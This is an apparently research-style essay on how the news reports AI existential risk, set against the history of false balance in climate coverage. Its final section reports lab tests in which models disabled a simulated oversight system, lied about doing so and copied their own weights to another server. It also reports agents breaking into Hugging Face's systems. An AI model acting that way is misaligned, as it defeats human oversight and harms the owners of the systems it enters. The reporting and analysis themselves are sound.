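Allaham and colleagues searched for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, using 41 terms that ranged from "ChatGPT" to "driverless car". They could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages. That left 42,853 articles from 27 countries, 43% of them from the United States. Using GPT-4o, they identified negative impacts in 16,312 of these articles.

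Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of those 16,312 articles. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6%. Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%, and environmental risks in 1.86%.

The 7.24% is a share of the articles about harm. It amounts to about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of all those downloaded. Existential risks made up 3.5% of the individual harms that GPT-4o listed. A writer could quote any of these percentages as the share of AI coverage devoted to existential risk. If GPT-4o made the same errors throughout as on the test summaries, all three are about a quarter too high.

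The differences between regions and political leanings were modest. Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of European articles about harm and 6.7% of North American ones. Among articles about harm from right-biased outlets, 9.1% mentioned it, compared with 6.8% from left-biased outlets. The figure for right-biased outlets in Oceania was much higher, at 23.1%, but it may come from only three articles. It matches 3 out of 13, and the same outlets' 61.5% for societal risks matches 8 out of 13.

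*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same team, covers 12,385 articles about AI harms from six countries. It uses the same months and news database as the first study, so it is not much of an independent check. Its list of risks is different and has no separate category for extinction. Articles about extinction fall under "AI system safety, failures & limitations", which appeared in 20.0% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones. This category is broader than existential risk, and its shares are nearly three times the existential-risk figure from the 27-country study.

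The category also includes unreliable chatbots. In Allaham and colleagues' examples from American news, left-biased outlets in this category wrote about how easily users could get round ChatGPT's guardrails, while right-biased outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind. Another category, discrimination and toxic content, appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-biased outlets and 24.9% from left-biased ones. The right-biased outlets often wrote about bias against conservatives, while the left-biased ones reported on matters such as mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour. Outlets with similar percentages in a category can therefore be reporting on very different things.

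In *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen used human coders and a much smaller sample of 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46% of them, and costs were more prominent in 37%. More than half mentioned AI's shortcomings, and 9% mentioned unforeseen risks or a "run-away train", but only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

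When every source quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% of articles mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12% when no source did. The sources didn't necessarily cause the favourable tone, since a reporter writing a favourable story may call the company that makes the product.

The largest sample, in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), is 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024. The researchers used software to group words that occur in similar contexts and then labelled the groups, rather than applying a codebook. They called one of the newspaper topics "X-risk Campaigns". The words closest to it include "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons", so it probably mixes warnings about extinction with the campaign against killer robots. The topic they labelled "Existential Risk", with words such as "singularity" and "wipe out",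 came from a separate collection of Twitter posts.

### Why doom can seem to dominate

Many people who work on AI have a different impression of the news. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, reports that computer scientists complain in private about relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". He also cites Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic of the "half of AI researchers" claim, who argues that an "AI panic" in journalism diverts attention from present harms.

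Nielsen thinks the larger problem is that reporters repeat what the industry tells them. In a 2018 study of British news, nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A later review of 30 studies found that coverage was largely positive and treated AI mainly as an economic story. Nielsen acknowledges, however, that most of this research predates the boom in generative AI.

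Separating the share of coverage from its volume resolves part of the conflict. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The number of articles per month rose from 132 to 842, a little over sixfold, though the paper's abstract calls the rise tenfold. The rise may be overstated because they found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. The share of articles that mentioned AGI stayed at about 1.9%, but their number rose from 15 in the first six months to 100 in the second. A general reader of these sites would therefore have come across AGI far more often, even though it appeared in about the same proportion of AI news.

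The share of articles with language about danger also rose, from 37.7% to 44.8%, and words such as "warn" became three times as common relative to the rest of the language. Because the total number of articles grew as well, about 377 articles a month contained language about danger, up from about 50. Much of the change came from stories about fraud and from vague references to "AI risks". In samples of 200 danger-related sentences from each period, the two coders classed 23 and 21 as existential, meaning they concerned a threat to humanity, before the launch and 33 and 35 after it. The later figure is still only about one sentence in six, and chance could explain some of the increase because the samples were small.

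All these studies count an article once, however many people read it, so their counts don't reflect prominence. A story is prominent if it leads the front page, has an alarming headline or reaches millions of people. Someone who saw ten stories about Jacob Coxon's resignation in one week could fairly say that doom dominated the news, even if those stories made up a tiny share of the year's articles about AI.

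Doom did not dominate AI news by number of articles up to late 2024. Weiss-Blatt's complaint about attention is harder to dismiss, because existential risk appeared in almost four times as many articles as environmental harm in the 27-country study. That doesn't prove that stories about existential risk displaced stories about environmental harm, since reporters might have ignored the environmental costs anyway.

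None of the samples includes the coverage of September 2026, and the most recent ends almost two years before it.

| Study | News sample | Period | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, three US newspapers | July 2021 to June 2022 | "a few articles" |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles, 18 websites | May 2022 to May 2023 | About 11% of danger-related sentences before ChatGPT, 17% after |
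| Anthis and colleagues | 371,312 newspaper articles | January 2018 to June 2024 | Topics such as "X-risk Campaigns" |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 articles about harm | January 2022 to October 2024 | 7.24% of articles |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 articles about harm | January 2022 to October 2024 | Not counted separately |

### What the coders did not record

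These studies also can't show how well journalists report probabilities. Vicsek and colleagues gave costs the same code whether an article presented them as possible or certain, unless it called them unlikely. "AI may end humanity" and "AI will end humanity" would therefore have received the same code. Anthis and colleagues deleted all numbers from the articles before looking for topics, which would have removed the figure from "a 10% chance of extinction".

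Ryazanov and colleagues analysed only sentences that named AI or ChatGPT, and did not trace pronouns back to earlier sentences. They would have excluded Evan Hubinger's "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", which names neither and uses "it" to refer to the previous sentence. In both studies by Allaham and colleagues, a carefully qualified estimate and a wild guess about extinction would fall into the same category.

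These choices were reasonable for studying which risks the news covers or how it describes AI. Nobody has measured how often journalists say whose probability they are quoting, what outcome and date it refers to, or how widely experts share it, though a six-item codebook could measure this.

| Item | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Attribution | Nobody, unnamed "experts", or a named person or survey |
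| Outcome | Undefined ("doom"), a broad catastrophe, or a specific event such as human extinction |
| Period | None, or the deadline given |
| Condition | Whether the story keeps, drops, changes or adds to the conditions in the original statement |
| Basis | Not stated, personal judgement, a survey, or a forecasting exercise |
| Disagreement | No other view, other views without their weight, or some indication of how common each view is |

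Coders would apply the first five items to every probability in a story, coding the headline and the text separately. CBS News's headline about Hubinger's estimate would get "none" for the period. The text of SFist's article would count as adding a condition because it includes the phrase "without proper safeguards". A story that sets Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% against Yann LeCun's dismissal would count as reporting other views without indicating how much expert support each has. If it also gave the spread of answers from a survey, it would get the highest code for disagreement.

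Attribution and period should be easy to code reliably. Conditions take longer because the coder has to find the original statement. Disagreement requires the most judgement, so researchers would need to report how well coders agreed on each item, since an average could hide poor agreement on the item that matters most for false balance.

Finding enough stories would also be difficult. If 2.8% of AI articles mention existential risk, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 28 that do, and even fewer would give a probability. Researchers could search for likely stories with a broad list of terms, then use a random sample to estimate how many the search missed.

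A language model could screen the articles first, but its precision falls when the feature is rare. If 100 of 10,000 articles contained a probability of catastrophe, and the model found 95 of them but also wrongly flagged 2% of the other 9,900, it would flag 293 articles, of which 198, about two-thirds, would be mistakes. People would have to check all 293, which is still far less work than reading 10,000.

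## How climate reporting moved from balance to consensus

Researchers have coded climate stories for false balance since the early 2000s, but nobody has done this for AI stories. Critics of science journalism still cite the first climate results, although climate coverage has changed a great deal since then.

### Four American newspapers

For *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) searched the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times and the Washington Post for news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 and sampled 636, leaving out editorials, letters and opinion columns. Only 340 of the 636 discussed whether humans were contributing to the warming.

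| How the article treated the cause of warming | Share of the 340 |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human and natural causes | 52.65% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on human causes | 35.29% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on doubt about human causes | 6.18% |
| Human causes only | 5.88% |

The famous 53% therefore represents 179 articles. Applying it to the full sample of 636 would nearly double that number. The Boykoffs thought that articles giving both views but emphasising human causes came closest to scientific opinion, so they objected to how much weight dissenters received rather than to their inclusion.

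Reporters practise balance by finding legitimate speakers on each side of a dispute and giving them roughly equal attention. This protects them from accusations of taking sides. It also substitutes for checking whether a scientific claim is true, which few reporters have the time or training to do. In 1995, for example, a Washington Post story set the worries of the president of the Maldives, a country threatened by rising seas, against the views of a London weather forecaster. He or she predicted that by 2000 people would probably regard the theory of man-made warming as the "biggest scientific gaffe of the century".

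The norm of balance can't fully explain the shift to balanced coverage, because reporters presumably followed it in 1988 and 1989 too, when most stories emphasised the human contribution to warming. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that humans were warming the planet, and George H. W. Bush promised during the presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Balanced accounts became common only in 1990, when reporters had an opposing side to quote. By then a small group of sceptical spokespeople had formed, and government officials, often using the sceptics' findings, had overtaken scientists as the most cited sources.

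The Boykoffs also coded 367 articles on what to do about warming. They found that 78% gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. They counted this as bias too, arguing that scientists agreed on the need for mandatory action. The science journalist John Fleck objected in Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) that they had confused scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. This is a fair criticism. Climatologists can estimate how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause, but they have no special authority over whether governments should limit emissions by law, and a newspaper should report several views on that. Fleck accepted that the Boykoffs had found a real problem in how journalists described the science.

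Fleck questioned whether balanced coverage misled anyone. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) cites polls in which most Americans accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate. However, in other polls between 1997 and 2007, about 60% of Americans thought scientists disagreed significantly about whether the world was warming. People can accept a finding and still underestimate how many experts accept it. Content analyses can't show whether newspapers caused that misperception, which would have to be tested with experiments on readers.

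### Doubt as a strategy

Cigarette makers had shown decades earlier how an industry could benefit from disputing scientific evidence. In 1954, after research linked smoking to lung cancer, they questioned the evidence and promised more research in a joint advertisement that ran in hundreds of American newspapers. A 1969 memo from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson contains the line "Doubt is our product". A company that follows this strategy doesn't have to win the argument, because it benefits for as long as reporters and politicians believe the question is unsettled.

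Parts of the fossil fuel industry took the same approach to climate change. In 1991 the Western Fuels Association, a coal supplier, ran a $510,000 campaign to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". In 1998 someone leaked a draft plan by oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups. According to Boykoff and Boykoff, the plan was to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views and train them in public relations, with $600,000 for work on the media. The groups would measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science, which is close to what the Boykoffs later counted.

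In 2002 the pollster Frank Luntz gave Republican politicians similar advice. He warned in a memo that voters would change their views on global warming if they came to believe the science was settled, and told the party to keep making "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". He gave this advice while acknowledging that the scientific debate was closing, though not yet closed.

Manufactured doubt is hard to tell from honest doubt because people can build it from true statements. The geneticist Steve Jones, who wrote the independent assessment in the BBC Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011), distinguishes sceptics, who change their minds when they see evidence, from denialists, who don't. Denialists demand an impossible standard of proof and treat any admission of doubt as conceding the argument, which puts honest scientists at a disadvantage.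 When Jones was writing, climatologists were still unsure how fast and how far temperatures would rise, and anyone who said so on air risked sounding unsure whether humans were causing the warming.

A reporter on a deadline can check who funds a guest, whether the guest has published any data, and whether scientists have already answered the guest's objection. It is harder to find out whether the guest would ever change their mind. Industry funding doesn't make a claim false, and someone without it can sincerely hold the same view. But a reporter who knows that a company has paid for a dispute has a reason to check how many researchers are on each side.

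### What the 97% counts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses published research, is the main authority on scientific opinion about the climate. Its first report, in 1990, said that the warming observed so far could be largely natural. According to Oreskes's *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, the panel had concluded by 1995 that there was strong evidence of a human effect. In 2001 it judged that most of the warming of the previous 50 years was likely due to greenhouse gases. It raised the probability of a human cause to more than 90% in 2007, and in 2014 it called human influence "extremely likely" to be the dominant cause, a term it defines numerically.

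This history weakens part of the Boykoffs' case. They treated balanced coverage from 1990 onwards as a departure from the science, but some of the balance in the first half of the 1990s was probably fair. Jones (2011) thought there had been a genuine debate two decades earlier. Different specialists may also have become convinced at different times. In a blog post (NASA, 2013), the writer guessed that experts on radiation in the atmosphere agreed in the 1980s, atmospheric scientists by the mid-1990s, and oceanographers and ice researchers in the early 2000s, but had no data to test this. The criticism doesn't apply to the later years of the Boykoffs' sample, when articles still gave the two sides equal attention.

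The historian Naomi Oreskes tested whether the official reports were hiding dissent. In a 2004 essay in Science, she sorted 928 abstracts of papers from 1993 to 2003. She judged that 75% explicitly or implicitly accepted the consensus and 25% took no position. She found none that disagreed. The essay said she had searched for "climate change", but the journal later corrected this to "global climate change", a search that produces far fewer papers (*Corrections and Clarifications*, 2005). The social scientist Benny Peiser claimed that several of the abstracts rejected the consensus, but withdrew the criticism, according to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics.

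Volunteers from that website then rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 for a much larger review, *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook et al., 2013).

| Position on human-caused warming | Abstracts | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Rejects | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Says the cause is uncertain | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
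| Takes no position | 7,930 | 66.4% | |

The 97% is thus a share of the papers that took a position, not of scientists. Many of the endorsements were implicit. An abstract on storing carbon in soil could count, for example, if it assumed that carbon emissions cause warming. The figure also doesn't measure how dangerous the researchers thought the warming would be.

Critics emphasized the papers that took no position. Ikon London Magazine reposted a comment claiming that the true level of agreement was 0.3%. The critics got this figure by counting only the few dozen abstracts that they thought explicitly blamed humans for most of the recent warming, and dividing by all 11,944. They had a point about definitions, because the study combined the claim that humans cause warming with the stronger claim that they cause most of it. But their method counts papers that took no position as failing to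 agree. Few genetics papers state that evolution happened, but that isn't evidence that geneticists doubt it.

The critics also complained that the volunteers had read only abstracts. To check the volunteers' ratings, Cook and colleagues asked the papers' authors to rate their own papers in full, and received ratings for 2,142. The volunteers had classed 62.5% of these papers' abstracts as taking no position or being undecided, but the authors put only 35.5% of the papers in that category. Among the papers that their authors rated as taking a position, 97.2% endorsed the consensus. Only 14% of the authors replied, so the check is imperfect, but it suggests that many of the abstracts that took no position came from papers that endorsed the consensus.

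How reviewers classify papers that state no position greatly affects how many count as endorsing the consensus. When Cook and colleagues reviewed nearly the same papers as Oreskes, they classed only 28% as endorsing it, compared with her 75%. Like her, they found none that rejected it. The scarcity of rejections is better evidence of consensus than any percentage of endorsements, because it doesn't depend on how reviewers count the papers that state no position.

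### The retreat of balance

Boykoff's *Flogging a dead norm* (2007) extended the original count to 2003–2006 and added British newspapers. Balanced accounts fell from more than a third of American articles in 2003 to about 3% in 2006. British coverage showed no major divergence from scientific opinion in any of these years. The British papers also ran more stories on the subject, 6,922 compared with 2,543 in the American ones, according to DeSmog's *Clumsy Media Bias Dwindling, But U.S. Still Behind the U.K* (2007). But the British sample consisted of the Times, the Independent and the Guardian, and a separate study of British tabloids found no improvement between 2000 and 2006.

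The largest of these studies, *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021), coded 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Of the 2,662 articles that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90% presented humans as a significant cause, about 6% gave natural causes equal weight, and 4% denied or played down the human role.

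In 2005, 92% of coverage was already accurate, so this study mostly describes the period after balanced reporting had declined. Over the 15 years, the trend in accuracy rose only from about 87% to 92%. Accuracy also varied widely between newspapers. It was 97% in the Toronto Star, but only 71% in Canada's National Post and 73% in Britain's Daily Mail and Mail on Sunday.

The 90% isn't directly comparable with the Boykoffs' results. McAllister and colleagues included letters and editorials, which the earlier study left out, so they may have understated the accuracy of ordinary news reports. They also left out the Wall Street Journal, which may have had the opposite effect, because a study of coverage from 2011 and 2012 found it among the papers most likely to challenge the consensus. They judged accuracy only on the cause of warming, so an article that blamed humans could have counted as accurate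 even if it claimed that climate change would end civilisation by 2030.

### Quoting dissenters to dismiss them

Brüggemann and Engesser (2017) found in *Beyond false balance* that dissenters still appeared in climate coverage from 2011 and 2012. They coded 936 articles from 25 news outlets in Britain, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States against four statements: the world is warming, humans are largely responsible, the effects will cause serious problems, and limiting them requires deep cuts in emissions. Only 2% to 4% of articles challenged any given statement, and fewer than five in the whole sample treated one as an open debate.

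Yet contrarians, as Brüggemann and Engesser call people who dispute these statements, appeared in almost a fifth of the articles, more often than the IPCC. More than 69% of the articles that mentioned or quoted contrarians presented them negatively, for instance by pointing out that they had no expertise in climate science. Brüggemann and Engesser call this dismissive quotation. A Guardian blog post, for example, quoted one of the three members of parliament who had voted against a climate law, then described sceptics as "a fringe within a fringe".

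Writers who favoured the contrarians tended to make the case themselves rather than quote them, though this finding rests on only 11 articles. A single columnist could affect a country's figures. Christopher Booker of the Daily Telegraph wrote 48% of the 77 British articles that challenged the consensus.

| Study | Sample | Years | Causes treated as an even dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boykoff and Boykoff | 340 articles, four US papers | 1988–2002 | 53% |
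| Boykoff | US papers | 2003 | more than a third |
| Boykoff | US papers | 2006 | about 3% |
| Brüggemann and Engesser | 936 articles, five countries | 2011–2012 | under 1% |
| McAllister and colleagues | 2,662 articles, five countries | 2005–2019 | 6% |

Counting how often dissenters appear is a poor way to measure false balance, because a rebuttal counts the same as a respectful interview. Cosmos' *New and old media give climate contrarians visibility* reports on an analysis of about 100,000 articles and blogs, in which contrarians appeared in 49% more items than scientists who supported the consensus. In 30 mainstream outlets, the difference was 1%.

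Quoting contrarians dismissively informs readers better than giving them equal treatment, but it still gives them a lot of space. Brüggemann and Engesser think journalists' interest in the fight between "warners" and "deniers" crowds out more useful debates about the climate. Their results may make journalism as a whole look better than it is, because they sampled only writers with at least two articles on the subject, who probably knew more about it than the average reporter.

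### The BBC

The BBC's charter requires it to treat controversial subjects with due impartiality, and the BBC took years to agree on what this meant for climate science. In 2008 its managers told the BBC Trust, then its governing body, that it made sense to focus on the consensus. In the Trust's 2011 review, Jones praised the BBC's science coverage overall but found that it applied the impartiality rules in an "over-rigid" way. For example, when an inquiry cleared climate researchers of dishonesty in 2010, the TV programme Newsnight let a prominent opponent speak first, last and longest, although the inquiry had rejected his claims.

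Some of the people Jones interviewed disagreed with him. John Bridcut, who had written an earlier report on impartiality for the BBC, said the BBC should not close down an argument while intelligent and articulate opponents remained, though they needn't get equal time. This rule could keep an argument open indefinitely, because there may always be articulate opponents, especially if somebody is paying them. Jones wanted editors to look at the evidence instead, which requires them to know more science.

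The problem seems to have been worse on air than in writing. Brüggemann and Engesser found that the BBC articles in their sample did not challenge the consensus and rarely quoted contrarians, while Jones took his examples from television and radio. A live interviewer can't look up the answer to a false claim before it airs, as a writer can before publishing. In 2014 Jones complained that BBC News was still making the same mistakes (Ponsford 2014, *BBC News sticking two fingers up to management*).

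In August 2017 the former chancellor Nigel Lawson, who chaired a group that campaigned against climate policy, made false claims on BBC Radio 4's Today programme. The broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, ruled in April 2018 that the presenter had not challenged him enough. On 6 September 2018 the BBC sent its journalists what was apparently its first formal guidance on reporting climate change (Hickman, 2018, *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*).

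In its briefing note *Climate Change*, the BBC admitted that it got coverage of the subject "wrong too often". It told journalists that they didn't need a "denier" for balance, just as they wouldn't invite someone to deny the result of a football match. The BBC did not ban such guests, but it wanted well-informed interviewers to challenge them. Sceptics could still debate how fast the climate would change or what governments should do, as long as the programme made their affiliations clear.

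The note also warned against exaggeration. Journalists could report that climate change makes a type of flood more frequent, but needed more evidence to say that it caused a particular flood. A list of misconceptions at the end included "We're doomed, and there's nothing we can do about it". But the note itself overstated the consensus by suggesting that scientists agreed 2°C of warming would be irreversible. The climate scientist Ed Hawkins, who welcomed the guidance as "long overdue", told Hickman that there was no such agreement.

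### Why coverage changed

Stronger evidence must be part of the explanation, since reporters could hardly have written confidently about a human cause that the IPCC itself still doubted in 1990, but it doesn't explain the timing. American stories became more balanced in the 1990s while the evidence was growing. In 2003 American papers still gave equal attention to both sides in more than a third of articles, while leading British papers, which had the same research to draw on, did not. The American figure then fell to 3% in 2006, a year before the IPCC's much firmer report.

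Climate reporters also came to know the subject better. An earlier study had found that many American reporters did not know which points climate scientists agreed on, but most of the journalists Brüggemann and Engesser surveyed did. Reporters may have learned from years of covering climate summits, or newspapers may have given the subject to people who already understood it. The surveyed journalists' own views also closely matched what their articles conveyed.

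Criticism of balance best fits the timing of the American shift, because the Boykoffs' study and Oreskes's essay both appeared in 2004, just before the steepest fall in balanced coverage. Experienced climate reporters also told other researchers that they had moved from balance to weight-of-evidence reporting. But Hurricane Katrina and Al Gore's film An Inconvenient Truth drew attention to the climate in 2005 and 2006, and nobody can say how coverage would have changed without them.

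Even at the BBC, where the record is unusually full, the causes of the change are hard to separate. New Weather Institute's *The BBC admits it got climate wrong* (2018) gives much of the credit to dozens of environmentalists who had announced in a letter that they would no longer appear on programmes that invited sceptics for balance. The letter came only weeks before the guidance, but the Ofcom ruling had come months earlier. In the email that accompanied the guidance, the BBC's head of news mentioned neither the letter nor the ruling, and wrote instead about a summer of extreme weather and younger audiences who wanted more climate journalism.

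Political events can move coverage in either direction. Accuracy in McAllister and colleagues' sample was lowest in 2010, at 82%, after hackers released climate researchers' emails in late 2009, a scandal known as Climategate, and the Copenhagen summit produced a disappointing agreement. Data from a Reuters Institute study of newspapers in six countries, covering 2007 and the time of the scandal, showed contrarian views in about a third of American articles. Accuracy in McAllister's sample was highest in 2015, at 96%, before governments reached the Paris climate agreement.

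Such swings don't necessarily mean that reporters changed how they treated dissent, because a change in the mix of stories can raise or lower the accuracy figures by itself. Reporters covering a scandal quote the accusers, while those covering treaty negotiations usually take human-caused warming for granted. Brüggemann and Engesser mention a study of coverage of UN climate conferences from 1997 to 2007 that found no contrarians, although American papers still ran many balanced stories for much of that period.

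To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare similar stories by the same reporters before and after each event. Brüggemann and Engesser surveyed journalists only once, in 2012, and McAllister and colleagues did not examine the causes. None of these studies followed individual reporters between 2003 and 2006, when balance largely disappeared from the American papers.

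## Whether the climate lesson applies to AI risk

Climate coverage improved when journalists stopped giving equal space to two sides with very unequal support among scientists. To apply that lesson to AI, journalists need to know how much support each side has, which varies greatly from one claim to another.

### The case for the comparison

With both climate change and AI, eminent scientists have warned of a danger that most people can't see for themselves, and businesses that would have to pay for precautions have reasons to prefer delay. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies may face pressure to cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop. Such a company benefits, as cigarette makers did, if the public thinks the science is unsettled, even if the company did nothing to create the doubt.

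Waiting for experts to agree is also risky. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make big decisions but may get it too late to act. Carbon dioxide poses a similar problem because much of it stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Bengio and colleagues describe the dilemma more evenly, adding that acting too early may leave governments stuck with measures that don't work.

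Tony Oweke, who used to represent 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that climate change and biodiversity show what scientific assessments can achieve when they are both politically legitimate and scientifically credible. This is an argument for a good AI panel, even if the panel reports that scientists disagree.

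People who warn about AI often compare it to risks other than climate change. A 2023 statement signed by Hinton, Bengio and Altman listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nuclear war may be the better parallel for a journalist, because experts don't agree on its probability either, and few editors dismiss the risk for that reason.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Climate scientists were explaining a trend that thermometers had measured, but nobody has measured a trend towards human extinction. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Scientists can use physics to estimate warming from an amount of carbon dioxide, but they have no accepted theory for estimating the chance of catastrophe from this growth in ability.

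Expert groups also disagree far more about AI than about climate. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk was eight times the superforecasters', and individual estimates varied much more.

| | Climate change | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Claim at issue | Humans are causing most of the current warming | Future AI could escape human control for good, and might kill everyone |
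| Evidence | Temperature records, physics, climate models | Experiments on current models, a few incidents, theoretical arguments, forecasts |
| Experts | Climate scientists from several established specialties | AI researchers, with no settled role for forecasters or social scientists |
| Assessment body | IPCC, which first reported in 1990 | International AI Safety Report, from 2025, and a UN panel, from 2026 |
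| Commercial interest | Fossil fuel companies gained from doubt | AI companies can gain from both alarm and reassurance |

The last row poses the most difficulty for applying the climate lesson to AI. Coal and oil companies paid people to question warnings about climate change, whereas some of the best-known warnings about AI come from companies that build it. Dario Amodei, for example, gave a 25% chance of things going really, really badly while his company went on developing AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue in *AI going rogue?* that powerful companies promote the story of AGI to raise their own value, and that developers who warn of AI out of control can count on attention. But industry leaders disagree about such warnings, and Jensen Huang has complained about "hurtful" predictions. The same company can benefit when investors believe its product will be immensely powerful and also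 when governments don't make it pay for precautions. Reporters therefore have to check for a commercial motive behind both warnings and dismissals.

Some of the contrast in the table comes from comparing different kinds of claim. The climate consensus is about what causes the warming. The studies that measured this consensus didn't cover how likely the warming was to destroy civilisation, and a climate scientist's p(doom) would also be a guess.

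### Who counts as an expert

Reporters could often discount climate contrarians because they had never published climate research. That test doesn't work for AI. Yann LeCun, who thinks doom is very unlikely, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

It helps to ask which part of the question each person is an expert in. Bengio and colleagues think humans would lose control only if AI had sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. Machine-learning researchers know most about the abilities, and people who study the behaviour of trained models know most about the tendencies. The setting depends on competition, regulation and what companies connect their systems to, so an economist or a political scientist may judge it better than either group. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement among experts to the same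 three factors, which suggests that few people are experts on the whole question.

Social scientists complain that AI risk scenarios neglect social processes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines two scenarios in which people gradually lose influence as AI takes over work, culture and government. Both include feedback that makes the danger worse, but none that reduces it, such as organised opposition. Jedlička points out that beliefs about the future can change it, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Similarly, fear of AI could produce a backlash that changes how AI develops. Climate scientists can set such reactions aside by calculating the warming for each level of emissions and leaving the level itself to politics, but AI researchers can't divide the work as cleanly.

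This is a good criticism of the scenarios, but adding sociologists wouldn't produce an agreed probability. Jedlička wants to widen the range of plausible futures, which would make forecasts less certain.

Company researchers are the hardest sources to classify. According to the UN panel's July report, private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. A reporter who ignores company staff loses the people who know the strongest models best, but those people have a stake in how the risk is judged.

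### How an official assessment describes loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* resembles an IPCC report more closely than any other AI assessment with several years of work behind it. It grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed a draft, but the writing team had the final say.

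Its contributors come from both sides of the dispute. Hinton was a senior adviser, and so were Arvind Narayanan, who thinks extinction probabilities are too unreliable for policy, and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer AI Impacts' survey. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. Agreement within such a mixed group means more than it would among like-minded people, although the report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent any individual's views.

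Bengio and colleagues mostly report disagreement about loss of control. Some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others don't, either because they think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the risk has "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity" but give no percentage, whereas the IPCC attaches numerical meanings to phrases such as "extremely likely". They also don't estimate how many experts hold each view, so a journalist can't learn from them where most experts stand.

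The evidence they describe is real but limited. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. In another test, researchers presented a model with files described as its own code and weights, and it copied them to a new server. But models failed at long tasks and at practical steps such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems couldn't cause a loss of control, and that nobody had enough evidence to tell whether the behaviour seen in tests would get worse. Computer Weekly reported both parts of this judgement, though either alone would have made a simpler story.

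That assessment used evidence published before December 2025 and was soon out of date. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reported that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and a permissive environment had all been present in a real system. These are essentially the three factors Bengio and colleagues had listed.

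Whether the incident counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. The panel defines it as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which could describe the agents for a time. Bengio and colleagues use the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, but people did stop the agents. A headline saying that humans had lost control of AI could be true under one definition and false under the other. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

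Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the panel, and two other panel members were senior advisers to the report, so the two assessments are not independent. They also differ in how they present uncertainty. The General Assembly asked the panel to document disagreements as well as consensus, but its July report hardly mentions the dispute over loss of control. Its examples of subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions include jobs and the misuse of biology, but not loss of control. A reporter who read only the panel's work would think experts agree more than they do.

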